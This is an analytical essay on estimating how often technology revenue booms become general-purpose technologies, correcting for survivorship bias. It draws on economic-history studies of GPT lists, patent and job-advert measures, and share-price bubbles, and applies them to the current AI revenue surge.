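# A survivorship-corrected base rate for revenue booms becoming general-purpose technologies

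## The question and the missing failures

A revenue boom is a rapid, large rise in the sales of a new technology. Some technologies that had one later became general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Other booms led to much less. Americans bought CB radios by the million in the 1970s, but today mainly truckers and hobbyists use them.

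A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome, in this case the share of revenue booms that led to a general-purpose technology. Forecasters use it as the starting probability for a new case, before they consider what is special about that case. The group of past cases, called the reference class, is hard to assemble for technology booms because the failures have left fewer traces than the successes.

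People want this base rate mainly because of AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's revenue has since been flat for two months, according to a report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). You and Bye offer two interpretations of such growth without choosing between them. AI may be on its way to automating and transforming the whole economy, in which case its sales need not level off as those of earlier industries did, or this may be the last big spurt before they do.

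One argument for the first reading is that past general-purpose technologies had early sales booms and AI is having one now, so AI is probably a general-purpose technology too. The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

### Two different shares

The first premise is about the share of general-purpose technologies that had revenue booms, but the conclusion depends on the share of booms that became general-purpose technologies. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose that out of 1,000 new technologies, 100 had an early revenue boom and six became general-purpose, including five that had a boom. Then 83% of the general-purpose technologies had a boom, but only 5% of the technologies that had a boom became general-purpose.

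Bayes' theorem, the rule that connects the two, reads in this case:

P(general-purpose, given a boom) = P(boom, given general-purpose) × P(general-purpose) ÷ P(boom)

With the invented numbers, that is 0.83 × 0.006 ÷ 0.10, which again gives 0.05. A history of successful technologies can supply only the first term on the right, so the last term, the frequency of booms among all new technologies, has to come from another source.

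Psychologists use the term "inverse fallacy" for confusing the probability of a hypothesis given the data with the probability of the data given the hypothesis. In *The inverse fallacy*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) gave 45 people a series of problems that asked for the first probability. The pattern of the participants' errors could be predicted from the second.

A boom is still evidence that a technology is general-purpose. It is strong evidence in the invented example, where 83% of the general-purpose technologies boomed and only about 10% of the other 994 did. Learning that a technology has boomed multiplies its odds of being general-purpose by almost nine. The probability is still only 5%, because the odds started at six to 994. The multiplier also depends on how often the other technologies boomed. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study the history of speculation in new technologies,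 make the same point with racehorses in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Suppose most Triple Crown winners ate more oats and grains than vegetables. A breeder should not change any horse's diet for that reason, since the horses that finished last may have eaten the same.

### How failures drop out of the count

Survivorship bias is the error caused by a sample that is more likely to leave out failures than successes. Mutual funds are the textbook case, and full records of them exist, including the funds that closed. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) follows the 485 actively managed funds in one category, large American companies of mixed style, that existed at the end of 2005. By the end of 2025, only 36.5% of them, about 177 funds, were still open. Only 6.4% of the original 485, about 31 funds, had stayed open and beaten the average of passive index funds.

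An investor who looks up the category today finds only the 177 surviving funds. Of those, 31 beat their passive rivals, so the success rate appears to be 17.5%. This is nearly three times the real figure because the 308 funds that did not survive are missing.

Fund closures distort the rate because bad funds close more often than good ones. S&P Global's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that, over five years, 23% of American equity funds that had been in the worst-performing quarter merged or were liquidated, against 10% of those in the best quarter. If there were 100 of each at the start, 77 bad funds and 90 good ones would remain, a mild bias that raises the good funds' share from 50% to 54%. The ratio between the two rates of disappearance matters, and it may well be much more lopsided for technologies, because authors write books about the ones that changed the world,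 while a product that sold well for six years and then stopped selling may leave behind only a few lines in an old trade directory.

### The correction

If the two rates are known, undoing the bias takes one line of algebra. Let S be the true number of booms that succeeded and F the number that failed. Let *s* be the share of the successes that people remember, and *f* the share of the failures. The record then contains *s* × S successes and *f* × F failures, and the odds of success in the record are (*s* × S) ÷ (*f* × F). Multiplying by *f* ÷ *s* gets back to S ÷ F:

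true odds of success = observed odds × (*f* ÷ *s*)

Odds are successes divided by failures, so odds of one to four mean a probability of one in five.

Take the 100 booms from before, five of which succeeded. People remember all five successes but only 10 of the 95 failures.

| | Successes | Failures | Odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booms that people remember | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 33% |
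| All booms | 5 | 95 | 0.053 | 5% |

The observed odds are 0.50, *f* is 10 ÷ 95 and *s* is 1. The product is 0.053, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. The same calculation gives the correct rate for the fund data. The odds among survivors are 31 to 146, and the list of survivors includes 146 of the 454 failures and all of the successes, because a fund had to survive to count as a success. The corrected rate is 6.4%.

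For funds, the correction is routine because the full list exists. For technologies, *f* is unknown, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. Suppose someone can name five successes and 10 failures, and is sure that no successes are missing. The true rate is 33% if those are all the failures, 20% if they are half, just under 5% if they are a tenth, and 1% if they are a fiftieth. Successes can also be missing, for instance when nobody recorded a technology's early sales separately, which makes the estimated rate too low. If the five known successes were half of the real total and there were 95 failures, the rate would be 10 out of 105, or 9.5%.

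Social scientists often choose lopsided samples on purpose. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, with war in only 1,042. They show that a researcher can keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful observations and lose very little, as long as the researcher later corrects for the sampling. If the sample included one peaceful observation in 100, war would make up 26% of it. Multiplying the odds of war in the sample by one hundredth recovers the true rate of 0.34%.

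This is legitimate because the researcher set the sampling rates and drew the cases at random within each outcome. Collective memory meets neither condition. Remembered failures are probably the biggest or most embarrassing ones, and they may come from different places and decades than the successes do. King and Zeng warn that a study that takes its liver-cancer patients from the local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole country also selects, unintentionally, for people who go to the doctor. Taking successful technologies from histories of the last two centuries and failed ones from the business press of the last thirty years would be the same kind of mistake.

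Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on bomber losses for the American military in the Second World War, solved a problem similar to estimating *f* when the failures have left no record. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found little documentary support for the popular story that Wald told the generals where to put the armour. Wald's surviving memoranda mostly deal with how to estimate the chance that a plane survives a given number of hits, using only the planes that came back. In the worked example that Casselman reproduces, 400 planes set out and 380 returned, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. If enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes and every hit was equally dangerous, the pattern of hits on the returning planes implies that each hit had about a 15% chance of downing a plane.

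So it may be possible to account for missing cases, given a plausible assumption about how they went missing. But Wald also knew that 400 planes had taken off. No one has kept a similar count of technology booms, and most of the work in estimating the base rate is finding a substitute.

### Sales, share prices and attention

A second difficulty is that existing lists of booms mostly record rises in companies' share prices or in press coverage, rather than in a technology's sales. The three often rise together, but any of them can rise without the others.

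Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble as a rise and fall in asset prices that departs from the profits the assets could be expected to earn. Their opening case is eToys, an online toy shop that investors valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million, an amount Toys "R" Us took in a single day. eToys was a spectacular share-price bubble, but it would not count as a revenue boom on its own. Its sales rose rapidly, by 40% a month according to its chief executive, but the rise was not large.

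Sales can also take off without a bubble forming. A bubble needs publicly traded shares in companies whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology, and Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that many important technologies came from diversified or private firms. Their clearest example is arc lighting, an early form of electric street lamp. The inventor Charles Brush lit up a square in Cleveland in 1879, and a local industry followed, with money from wealthy Clevelanders who mostly held on to their shares. In London, where small investors could buy shares on two weeks' credit, the same Brush system became part of a full-blown bubble in the spring of 1882. A historian who collected cases from share prices would find only the London case.

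Share prices are also a poor guide to failure. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* distinguishes the claim that AI is a bubble from the claim that it will have no lasting economic effect. Railways in the late nineteenth century and information technology in the dot-com years ruined many investors but raised productivity in the long run, so treating a share-price crash as evidence that a technology failed would misclassify both.

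Press attention tracks sales even less closely, because it follows whatever makes a good story. Goldfarb and Kirsch remark that human flight made a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. They also found no popular narrative of riches around polyester or the laser, though both later sold in quantity. Lists built on press attention will therefore tend to omit industrial materials and components, and to include products that were widely covered before any had been sold.

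### Four choices

Even with perfect records of sales, two careful people could arrive at different base rates, because four decisions come before the counting.

Anyone estimating this base rate has to decide which cases to count. AI could be grouped with every product whose sales once rose tenfold in a few years, or only with technologies that firms in many industries were buying. The narrower class looks more like AI, but it has fewer members and hindsight can bias it, because a historian who judges afterwards which technologies had wide uses will include the successes by definition. A safer rule is one that could have been applied at the time of the boom, to a source list (a sampling frame) such as a census or company database that was compiled without regard to how things turned out.

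The base rate also depends on how success is defined. Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says* reports on researchers who recalculated how many active American equity funds had lagged over twenty years. They used the returns of closed funds up to the date of closure instead of scoring every closed fund as a loser, weighted funds by size, and compared them with real passive funds instead of a hypothetical benchmark. The share that lagged fell from 92% to 55%. "General-purpose technology" is a much vaguer standard than "beat the index", so there is presumably more room for disagreement about what counts.

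The success rate also depends on the time window, the number of years after the start of a boom within which success must appear. In the fund category described earlier, the rate is 32.1% over one year and 6.4% over twenty. For a fixed set of technology booms, by contrast, a longer window can only add successes. A technology that took forty years to spread through the economy counts as a failure if the window is twenty years.

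The last problem is that a long window leaves some booms too recent to judge. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Suppose that 15 of the 95 failures in the worked example are undecided. Scoring them as failures gives a base rate of 5%, and leaving them out gives 5 in 85, or 5.9%. If all 15 eventually succeeded, the base rate would be 20%. Counting only booms old enough for the whole window to have passed avoids guessing, but it discards the recent cases, which may be the ones most like AI.

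## What counts as success: the lists of general-purpose technologies

A base rate needs a rule for deciding which booms succeeded. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper of 1995, and later writers usually take three criteria from their work:

- Firms in a wide range of industries use the technology.
- It goes on improving long after its introduction.
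- It makes invention easier in the industries that use it.

The wording of the definition varies. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, credit the 1995 paper with only two features, general use and complementary invention. The three-part version that economists now test comes from a 2010 review by Bresnahan.

The third criterion separates a general-purpose technology from one that is merely popular. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a feedback loop in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. An advance in the technology makes research more productive in an industry that uses it, and the resulting inventions lead the technology's makers to improve it again. Electric motors are an example. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, so those that needed the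 most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, this rearrangement helped lead to Ford's assembly line.

### The list of 24

The best-known list is in *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar that covers 10,000 years of technological change. The list has 24 entries, grouped here by when each began to have an impact.

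| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Prehistory and antiquity | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Medieval and early modern | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 18th and 19th centuries | Factory system, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine |
| 20th century onwards | Electricity, motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, lean production, computer, internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

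The three economists chose the entries by writing case histories, not by scoring a sample of technologies. For each candidate, they looked for historical evidence of certain characteristics. They named four characteristics in 1998 and six in their later review. The six are links with the technologies that support the candidate, links with the technologies it makes possible, transforming effects on economic and often social or political life, a lack of close substitutes, a wide range of applications, and a crude beginning followed by long improvement.

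The three-masted sailing ship is an example. Bekar and colleagues point out that it developed together with better rigging, hulls and navigation. It allowed ocean trade on a scale that led to new or much better institutions, such as joint-stock companies and marine insurance, and moved Europe's economic centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic coast. Nothing else could replace it on the oceans until the iron steamship. The sailing ship carried freight, passengers, guns and messages, and it grew out of simpler vessels such as the Portuguese caravel.

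Even if this list is complete and every entry belongs on it, it doesn't give a success rate, because it contains no failures. Twenty-four successes would be a rate of 50% out of 48 attempts, but 1% out of 2,400. Adding a twenty-fifth success would hardly narrow that range. The list also doesn't show what share of general-purpose technologies had revenue booms, because it doesn't record sales, and 10 of the entries are older than any usable sales statistics.

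The method can't supply the missing failures either, because a technology qualifies only if it has spread across the economy. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the characteristics that could have made them general-purpose. Engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide adoption, so they are not on the list, but a base rate needs to include such cases in its denominator.

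The list also includes two entries, biotechnology and nanotechnology, that are closer to forecasts than to successes. The same economists still call both "emerging" in their later review.

### Where to draw the line

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks economists apply the label "general-purpose technology" too loosely. Bekar and colleagues quote two of his examples from 2011: the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, and the felt-tipped pen, which has many purposes but little effect. Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to justify a common category.

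Jeffrey Funk, a critic of technology hype, complains that the label feeds it. There is some evidence for this in the academic literature. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, list published claims that blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing, cloud computing and the internet of things are general-purpose. They find that such claims generally rest on widespread use or interest and disregard the other two criteria. (This is Avi Goldfarb. The co-author of *Bubbles and Crashes* is Brent Goldfarb.)

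Bekar and colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They accept that some technologies will narrowly fail to qualify, since technologies range continuously from very specific to very general. They argue that economists have the same difficulty with monopoly and oligopoly but still find those categories useful.

That defence is reasonable for a concept in economic theory, but it helps less with counting, because successes are few and a handful of marginal cases can change the total a lot. Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, asks why the list includes ships but not screws, when almost every mechanical device needs screws. Bekar and colleagues later answered that each use of a screw has a close enough substitute. Cave and colleagues reject the substitutes criterion altogether. Gas and electricity companies competed for the household market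 in the 1930s, so electricity had a substitute in some of its main uses, yet nobody proposes removing it from the list.

A more consequential disagreement is whether a general-purpose technology must visibly affect the whole economy. Some economists include a lasting aggregate impact in the definition. Bekar and colleagues do not, and they give the laser as an example. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later inventions would have been impossible without them, so the laser meets all six conditions. But it fitted into the existing economy without great disruption, so a definition that requires an economy-wide effect would exclude it.

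People disagree about electricity over the same issue. In 2014, the economists Ristuccia and Solomou found that electricity had brought only modest productivity gains, and argued that this put the usefulness of the whole theory in doubt. Bekar and colleagues think such tests misread the theory. Early models were designed to produce a slowdown in productivity followed by a surge, but later models don't predict that pattern. In simulations of Carlaw and Lipsey's 2011 model, the arrival of a general-purpose technology has no consistent connection with faster or slower growth, because several of them usually overlap and their effects often cancel out.

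Bekar and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can disprove that a technology is general-purpose. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper: finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one proves nothing, because one might have looked in the wrong place. On this view, a historian can show that electricity is general-purpose but can never rule out another technology.

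That rule cannot be used for a base rate, since most cases have to end up as failures. The same passage suggests a solution. Looking around the room can refute the claim that there is a visible angel in it. Similarly, checking records can refute the claim that "firms in most industries were using this technology within 40 years of its boom". The definition needs a deadline and a measurable threshold to be usable for counting.

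### Testing with patents

Patents were the first candidate for such a measurement. If an invention has wide uses, later patents from many different fields should cite it. To score a patent, a researcher collects the later patents that cite it, sorts them by field and works out each field's share of the citations. The usual score is then

generality = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

where *s*₁ is the first field's share, and so on. A patent with ten citations from one field scores 0. If two citations come from each of five fields, every share is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

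In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this approach to electricity, using patents from the 1920s and the citations they received between 1976 and 2002. Electricity patents were highly original, but they had lower generality scores, fewer citations and shorter useful lives than patents in other fields, with the gap in generality especially clear against chemicals. Moser and Nicholas concluded that their results contradicted the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

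The best of Bekar and colleagues' several objections is that patent citations record legal relationships rather than technical dependence on electricity. Someone who patents a washing machine or a radio has no reason to cite the invention of electric power. Much of the reorganisation of factories around electric motors was never patented. The data also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's largest applications. It is hard to name an activity in a modern economy that doesn't depend on electricity somewhere, so the score probably measures something much narrower than general use.

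Patent measures have other weaknesses. Bronwyn Hall and Trajtenberg, who pioneered several of them, warned in 2006 that they gave inconsistent results and that citations less than about ten years old are not very informative. Sergio Petralia avoided the wait in 2020 by not using citations. He measured how fast patents in a technology multiply, how many other patent classes it is mentioned in and how many it appears alongside. But patents record invention rather than widespread adoption, which is half of what the definition requires.

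### Testing with job adverts

Goldfarb and colleagues use job adverts instead, reasoning that a firm has to hire people who know a technology to adopt it or do research with it. Their data cover about 202 million American adverts posted online between January 2010 and October 2019. They examine 21 technologies that had appeared on the research firm Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and were also listed as skills in the job database.

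They assign an advert to a technology if it asks for a matching skill, and mark it as a research job if it also lists skills such as laboratory research. They sort the adverts by industry and calculate a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. It would be 0 if the technology's adverts were spread equally across industries and close to 1 if nearly all of them came from one. A low coefficient indicates wide use when calculated for all adverts, and that many industries are inventing things with the technology when calculated for research adverts alone. They measure the remaining criterion, continuing improvement, by the number of research adverts and their share of the technology's total.

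Six of the 21 technologies, all data-related, often appeared in the same adverts. For example, more than half of the 2019 adverts for natural language processing also asked for machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues used machine learning to represent the group, which left 16 technologies to rank. These are the 2019 figures for half of them.

| Technology | Gini, all adverts | Research adverts | Research share | Gini, research adverts |
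|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| 3D printing | 0.75 | 1,569 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| Blockchain | 0.77 | 524 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| Virtual reality | 0.85 | 1,075 | 8.1% | 0.90 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.90 | 441 | 40.8% | 0.94 |

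Machine learning ranked first of the 16 on the number and the spread of research adverts, fourth on the research share and fifth on general spread. No other technology did well on all four measures. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that machine learning and related technologies, taken together, are relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They consider cloud computing and robotics possible, and most of the rest unlikely in their current form. Nanotechnology had only 1,081 adverts of any kind in 2019, slightly fewer than in 2010, which casts some doubt on its place on the list of 24.

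The measures agree fairly well with patent measures modelled on Petralia's, and they help to predict the number of patents in a technology five years later. But they only rank technologies against one another. Goldfarb and colleagues had no adverts from the years when an established general-purpose technology was emerging, so they could not say what score is high enough to count as one. The result also depends heavily on the date of the test. In 2010 machine learning had only 7,255 adverts and a Gini coefficient of 0.78, and they acknowledge that it would not have looked like a candidate. The later discussion of undecided cases covers how long to wait before calling a boom a failure.

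### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

The tests so far concern how widely a technology spreads. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) examine how a technology affects productivity (output per hour of work) and how long the effect lasts. They distinguish three kinds of invention, each named after an example.

Light bulbs made work safer and easier to see. As workplaces installed them, output per hour rose, and once nearly every workplace had them, the rise stopped. If better lighting adds 5% to output per hour and takes 20 years to spread, productivity growth is about a quarter of a percentage point higher for those 20 years. Growth then returns to its old rate, but output per hour stays 5% higher.

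The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, represents general-purpose technologies. It has the same direct effect as the light bulb, but it also prompts further inventions, each of which spreads over its own period. Growth stays higher as long as these new waves keep coming. If four waves of the size just described start ten years apart, growth is higher for 50 years instead of 20, and output per hour ends up almost 22% higher.

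The compound microscope belongs to a third group, "inventions of methods of invention", which make research more productive. Other examples are the telescope, the DNA sequencer and the corporate laboratory. More productive research leads to more inventions every year, so in principle growth is higher for as long as the improvement in research lasts. A technology can belong to more than one group, as the printing press does, which is on both this list and the list of 24.

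Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope. They find the case for continuing improvement the clearest. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The case for related inventions is somewhat weaker, and wide adoption is the hardest of the three to establish. When they wrote, in July 2025, roughly 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, according to a representative Census Bureau survey. A McKinsey survey found 72%, but it drew heavily on large companies and counted use in any part of the business. Adoption has grown since then.

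Baily and colleagues' evidence for the microscope mostly shows that researchers use AI. Scientists made up 0.9% of employment but accounted for an estimated 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude, and about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI on their earnings calls in connection with research. None of this measures whether research got faster. Baily and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, which explains that they removed a materials science study from their paper after its author's institution questioned it, and adds that credible evidence on the point would be timely.

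They expect generative AI to make a noteworthy contribution to the level of productivity, but they leave its size and timing, and therefore its effect on the growth rate, wide open.

### A ladder of outcomes

Each boom is rated at the highest of four levels of success it reaches within the time window. Four levels distinguish television from CB radio, which a simple split between success and failure would treat as the same result. They also let readers recount with a different threshold for success.

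| Rung | What has to have happened | Effect on productivity across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The industry collapsed | Sales fell to a small fraction of their peak and stayed there | None that lasts |
| 2. A lasting but bounded industry | Sales held up or levelled off, but the technology prompted few inventions in other industries | At most a one-off rise in its level |
| 3. A general-purpose technology | Most industries used it, it kept improving, and they invented new things with it | Often a series of rises over decades |
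| 4. A change in long-run growth | The economy's growth rate rose above its earlier trend and stayed there | A lasting rise in its growth rate |

The microscope group has no rung of its own because it describes how a technology works, not what became of it. A new research tool could end up on any rung.

Television belongs on the second rung. It sold in enormous numbers, improved for decades and changed how people spend their evenings, but most industries do not use televisions to make or invent things. It is not among the 24, and Bekar and colleagues mention it only as one of many products that electricity made possible. Television screens led to computer displays, but that seems a weak reason to rank television higher.

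Electric power is on the third rung by almost any standard. Whether it reached the fourth depends on whether growth is compared with the earlier trend or with a world without electricity. In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, growth slows and eventually stops if no new general-purpose technologies arrive, so electricity could have been essential to twentieth-century growth without raising the rate above its earlier level. The fourth rung as defined here requires a rise above the earlier trend, because only that trend can be observed. Electric power therefore stays on the third. It is not obvious that any single technology has reached the fourth. According to Mokyr, even *Economic Transformations* treats steam power as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. The discussion of timelines covers whether AI could reach the fourth rung.

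The light bulb's rung depends on whether it is counted separately from electric power. Taken alone, it is a second-rung case, as Baily and colleagues' use of it implies. But they also note that demand for lighting led to the first central power stations, and Bekar and colleagues insist that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, never a single device. On that view, the light bulb was an early part of electric power. If the three cases are coded separately, one in three reached the third rung. Merging the light bulb into electric power gives one in two. Keeping it separate but counting it as third-rung because electric power got there gives two in three. The safest practice is to code the product people were buying during the boom and to record in a separate column any larger technology it became part of.

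The result depends even more on the definition of success. All three cases count as successes if the standard is a lasting industry, one does if the standard is a general-purpose technology, and none does if the standard is a change in long-run growth.

The same thing happens with the longer lists. Fourteen of the 24 entries date from the eighteenth century or later. Three of those, the factory system, mass production and lean production, are ways of organising work and have no sales of their own. That leaves 11, or 12 with the laser. The strictest scholars whom Bekar and colleagues discuss recognise at most three: steam, electrification and perhaps information technology. If there had been 200 revenue booms over the same period, including one for each of these technologies, the base rate would be 6% on the broad definition and 1.5% on the strict one.

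## A sample of 88 major innovations

The 200 booms in that calculation are hypothetical. A real count would need a list of technologies compiled without regard to how they turned out. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) comes closer to this than most writing on bubbles because it deliberately includes technologies that speculators ignored. It covers 88 innovations, of which 58 appeared between 1850 and 1970 and 30 are more recent. The sample suits the book's question of why some new technologies set off share-price bubbles and others don't, but it is much less useful for estimating how many booms lead to something important.

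### How they chose the cases

Goldfarb and Kirsch took the 58 from research on "long waves", the theory that economies go through cycles of growth and stagnation of roughly 50 years, driven partly by major innovations. Scholars in that field had already identified innovations they considered economically and socially significant.

Goldfarb and Kirsch started from such a list for the reason the racehorse example illustrates. An economist who studies only bubbles can't tell whether inexperienced investors help cause them, because such investors might be just as common when no bubble forms. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore wanted technologies that could all plausibly have attracted speculation, whether or not they did. They found no earlier study that systematically compared cases with and without bubbles.

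As a result, the sample includes both radio and insulin. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin had dramatic effects on children's health, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin.

For each innovation, they read commercial histories and newspapers of the time to learn how people expected to make money from it. They also looked for a rise and fall in share prices, using a seven-year moving window. No database covered the early decades, so they reconstructed a price series for the telephone from old Boston newspapers. Bell shares climbed from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to about $150 by the summer of 1884 and later recovered to between $200 and $230.

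Some cases, such as television, are hard to classify. The book's summary describes booms and busts in the telephone and television, though milder than those in radio. But Kirsch told Federal News Network in 2019 that television "ends up not being a bubble", because share prices rose and then mostly held.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call any substantial rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode". They reserve "bubble" for an episode that coincided with an influx of inexperienced investors and a recognisable story about the technology. Those two features are also among the four causes they propose, so the definition guarantees part of the association between the causes and bubbles. The definition makes sense if a bubble means that people were fooled, but boom and bust episodes allow a cleaner test because they depend on prices alone.

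### What makes a bubble likely

Their framework has four factors:

- Nobody yet knows which companies will make money from the technology, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on the technology.
- A story, or "narrative", convinces many investors at once that the technology will pay.
- Inexperienced investors are entering the market.

Uncertainty, the first factor, was high in early radio. In the 1920s, observers could not tell whether the big profits would come from stations, sets or transmitters. Department stores broadcast programmes at a loss to attract shoppers, while RCA broadcast to sell more radio sets. Aviation shows how powerful a story can be. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies offered shares to the public.

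Goldfarb and Kirsch developed the framework on the 58 older innovations and then tried it on the 30 recent ones, which include the internet, the personal computer and laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. Because they fixed the framework first, they couldn't adjust it to fit the new cases. They claim only that the factors make a bubble more likely, and they discuss several technologies that, under the framework, should have had a bubble but didn't.

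None of the four factors measures how useful the technology is. Brush's arc lamps were the same technology in London and Cleveland, but only London had a bubble. The lamps impressed the public in both cities, and nobody in either knew which business model would work. The main difference was who could buy the shares.

Cleveland's wealthy investors backed some electric lighting companies, and perhaps forty dubious promoters also tried to raise money there, apparently with little success. A New York listing would not have helped them much, because the exchange limited the number of securities it traded and required buyers to settle the next day. The London exchange listed anything for which there was a market, charged lower commissions and gave two weeks' credit. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with an authorised capital of £9 million. In mid-May, shares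 in the main Brush company in Britain lost £600,000 in value in three days.

A bubble may itself make a technology more or less likely to succeed. After the London crash, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had electric light. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner write that a bubble may also help, by funding projects that an efficient market would have funded less. They cite the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several beneficial technologies would not have been developed without bubbles.

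### Reversing the figure

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) examined a separate sample of 51 major innovations that companies introduced between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles in the parent companies' share prices in 73% of cases, or about 37. They counted any rapid rise and subsequent decline as a bubble. *Bubbles and Crashes* also requires an influx of inexperienced investors, so its definition would probably give a lower share.

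The 73% figure doesn't show that a technology having a bubble is likely to succeed, because both samples consist of innovations that someone had already judged to be major. Goldfarb and Kirsch are right to compare innovations in different circumstances, but for the present purpose nearly all of their innovations are successes. A product that sold well for a few years and then vanished could be included only if a scholar of long waves had thought it important.

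The sample does include a few disappointments. For example, the book has a history of the rotary (Wankel) engine, which never replaced the ordinary piston engine in cars. Perhaps scholars listed it while its prospects still looked good. A handful of such cases is not enough for the survivorship correction, which requires knowing what fraction of all failures they represent.

So 73% is the probability of a bubble, given that an innovation is major. Reversing it to get the probability that an innovation is major, given a bubble, takes two more numbers. One is *m*, the share of all new technologies that turn out to be major. The other is *b*, the share of the remaining technologies that have bubbles. Bayes' rule then gives

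P(major, given a bubble) = 0.73 × *m* ÷ (0.73 × *m* + *b* × (1 − *m*))

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new technologies are major, and that 5% of the other 950 have bubbles. About 37 major technologies and 48 minor ones then have bubbles, so a technology with a bubble has a 43% chance of being major. The table gives the result for other invented values.

| Share of technologies that are major (*m*) | 1% of the others have bubbles | 5% of the others have bubbles | 20% of the others have bubbles |
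|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| 5% | 79% | 43% | 16% |
| 10% | 89% | 62% | 29% |

The answers range from 4% to 89%, and all are consistent with the finding of Sorescu and colleagues. A more accurate figure from them would not narrow the range much. If only 40% of major innovations had bubbles, the middle value would fall from 43% to 30%, whereas raising *b* from 5% to 20% would lower it from 43% to 16%.

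*b* may be low, because a bubble needs a pure play, meaning a listed company devoted to the technology, and most minor technologies probably never have one. On the other hand, when the public is eager to buy, promoters have a strong incentive to float companies with weak products. Neither sample can show whether *b* is low, because both leave out the technologies it describes.

Even a reliable value for the probability that a technology is major would not be the base rate, because "major" is a much weaker criterion than "general-purpose". *Bubbles and Crashes* includes histories of nylon stockings, the automatic watch and phototypesetting (setting type photographically). These mattered to their own industries but reach at best the second rung on the ladder of outcomes. If one in eight of the major innovations with bubbles were general-purpose, the 43% in the example would fall to about 5%.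 That would still be a rate for share-price bubbles, whereas the base rate concerns booms in sales.

The sample could still help show whether major innovations with revenue booms climbed higher on the ladder than those without. A researcher could place each of the 88 on the ladder and record its early sales growth. Suppose that eight of the 88 were general-purpose and that six of those eight had a boom, as did 32 of the other 80. Then 9% of the whole sample would be general-purpose, compared with 16% of the innovations that boomed. This result would apply only to technologies whose importance was already clear.

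Sorescu and colleagues offer a hint of what such a comparison might show for share prices. Bubbles tended to be larger for more radical innovations, but they were also larger for innovations that were more visible to the public when they went on sale. Bubble size therefore partly reflects how well known an innovation was.

### The score for AI

In 2025, a WIRED article applied the framework to AI. Brent Goldfarb found all four factors present and gave AI an 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. The article's closest historical parallels are aviation and broadcast radio, which also combined great uncertainty with a powerful story and had shares that small investors could buy. Both contributed to the stock-market bubble that burst in 1929.

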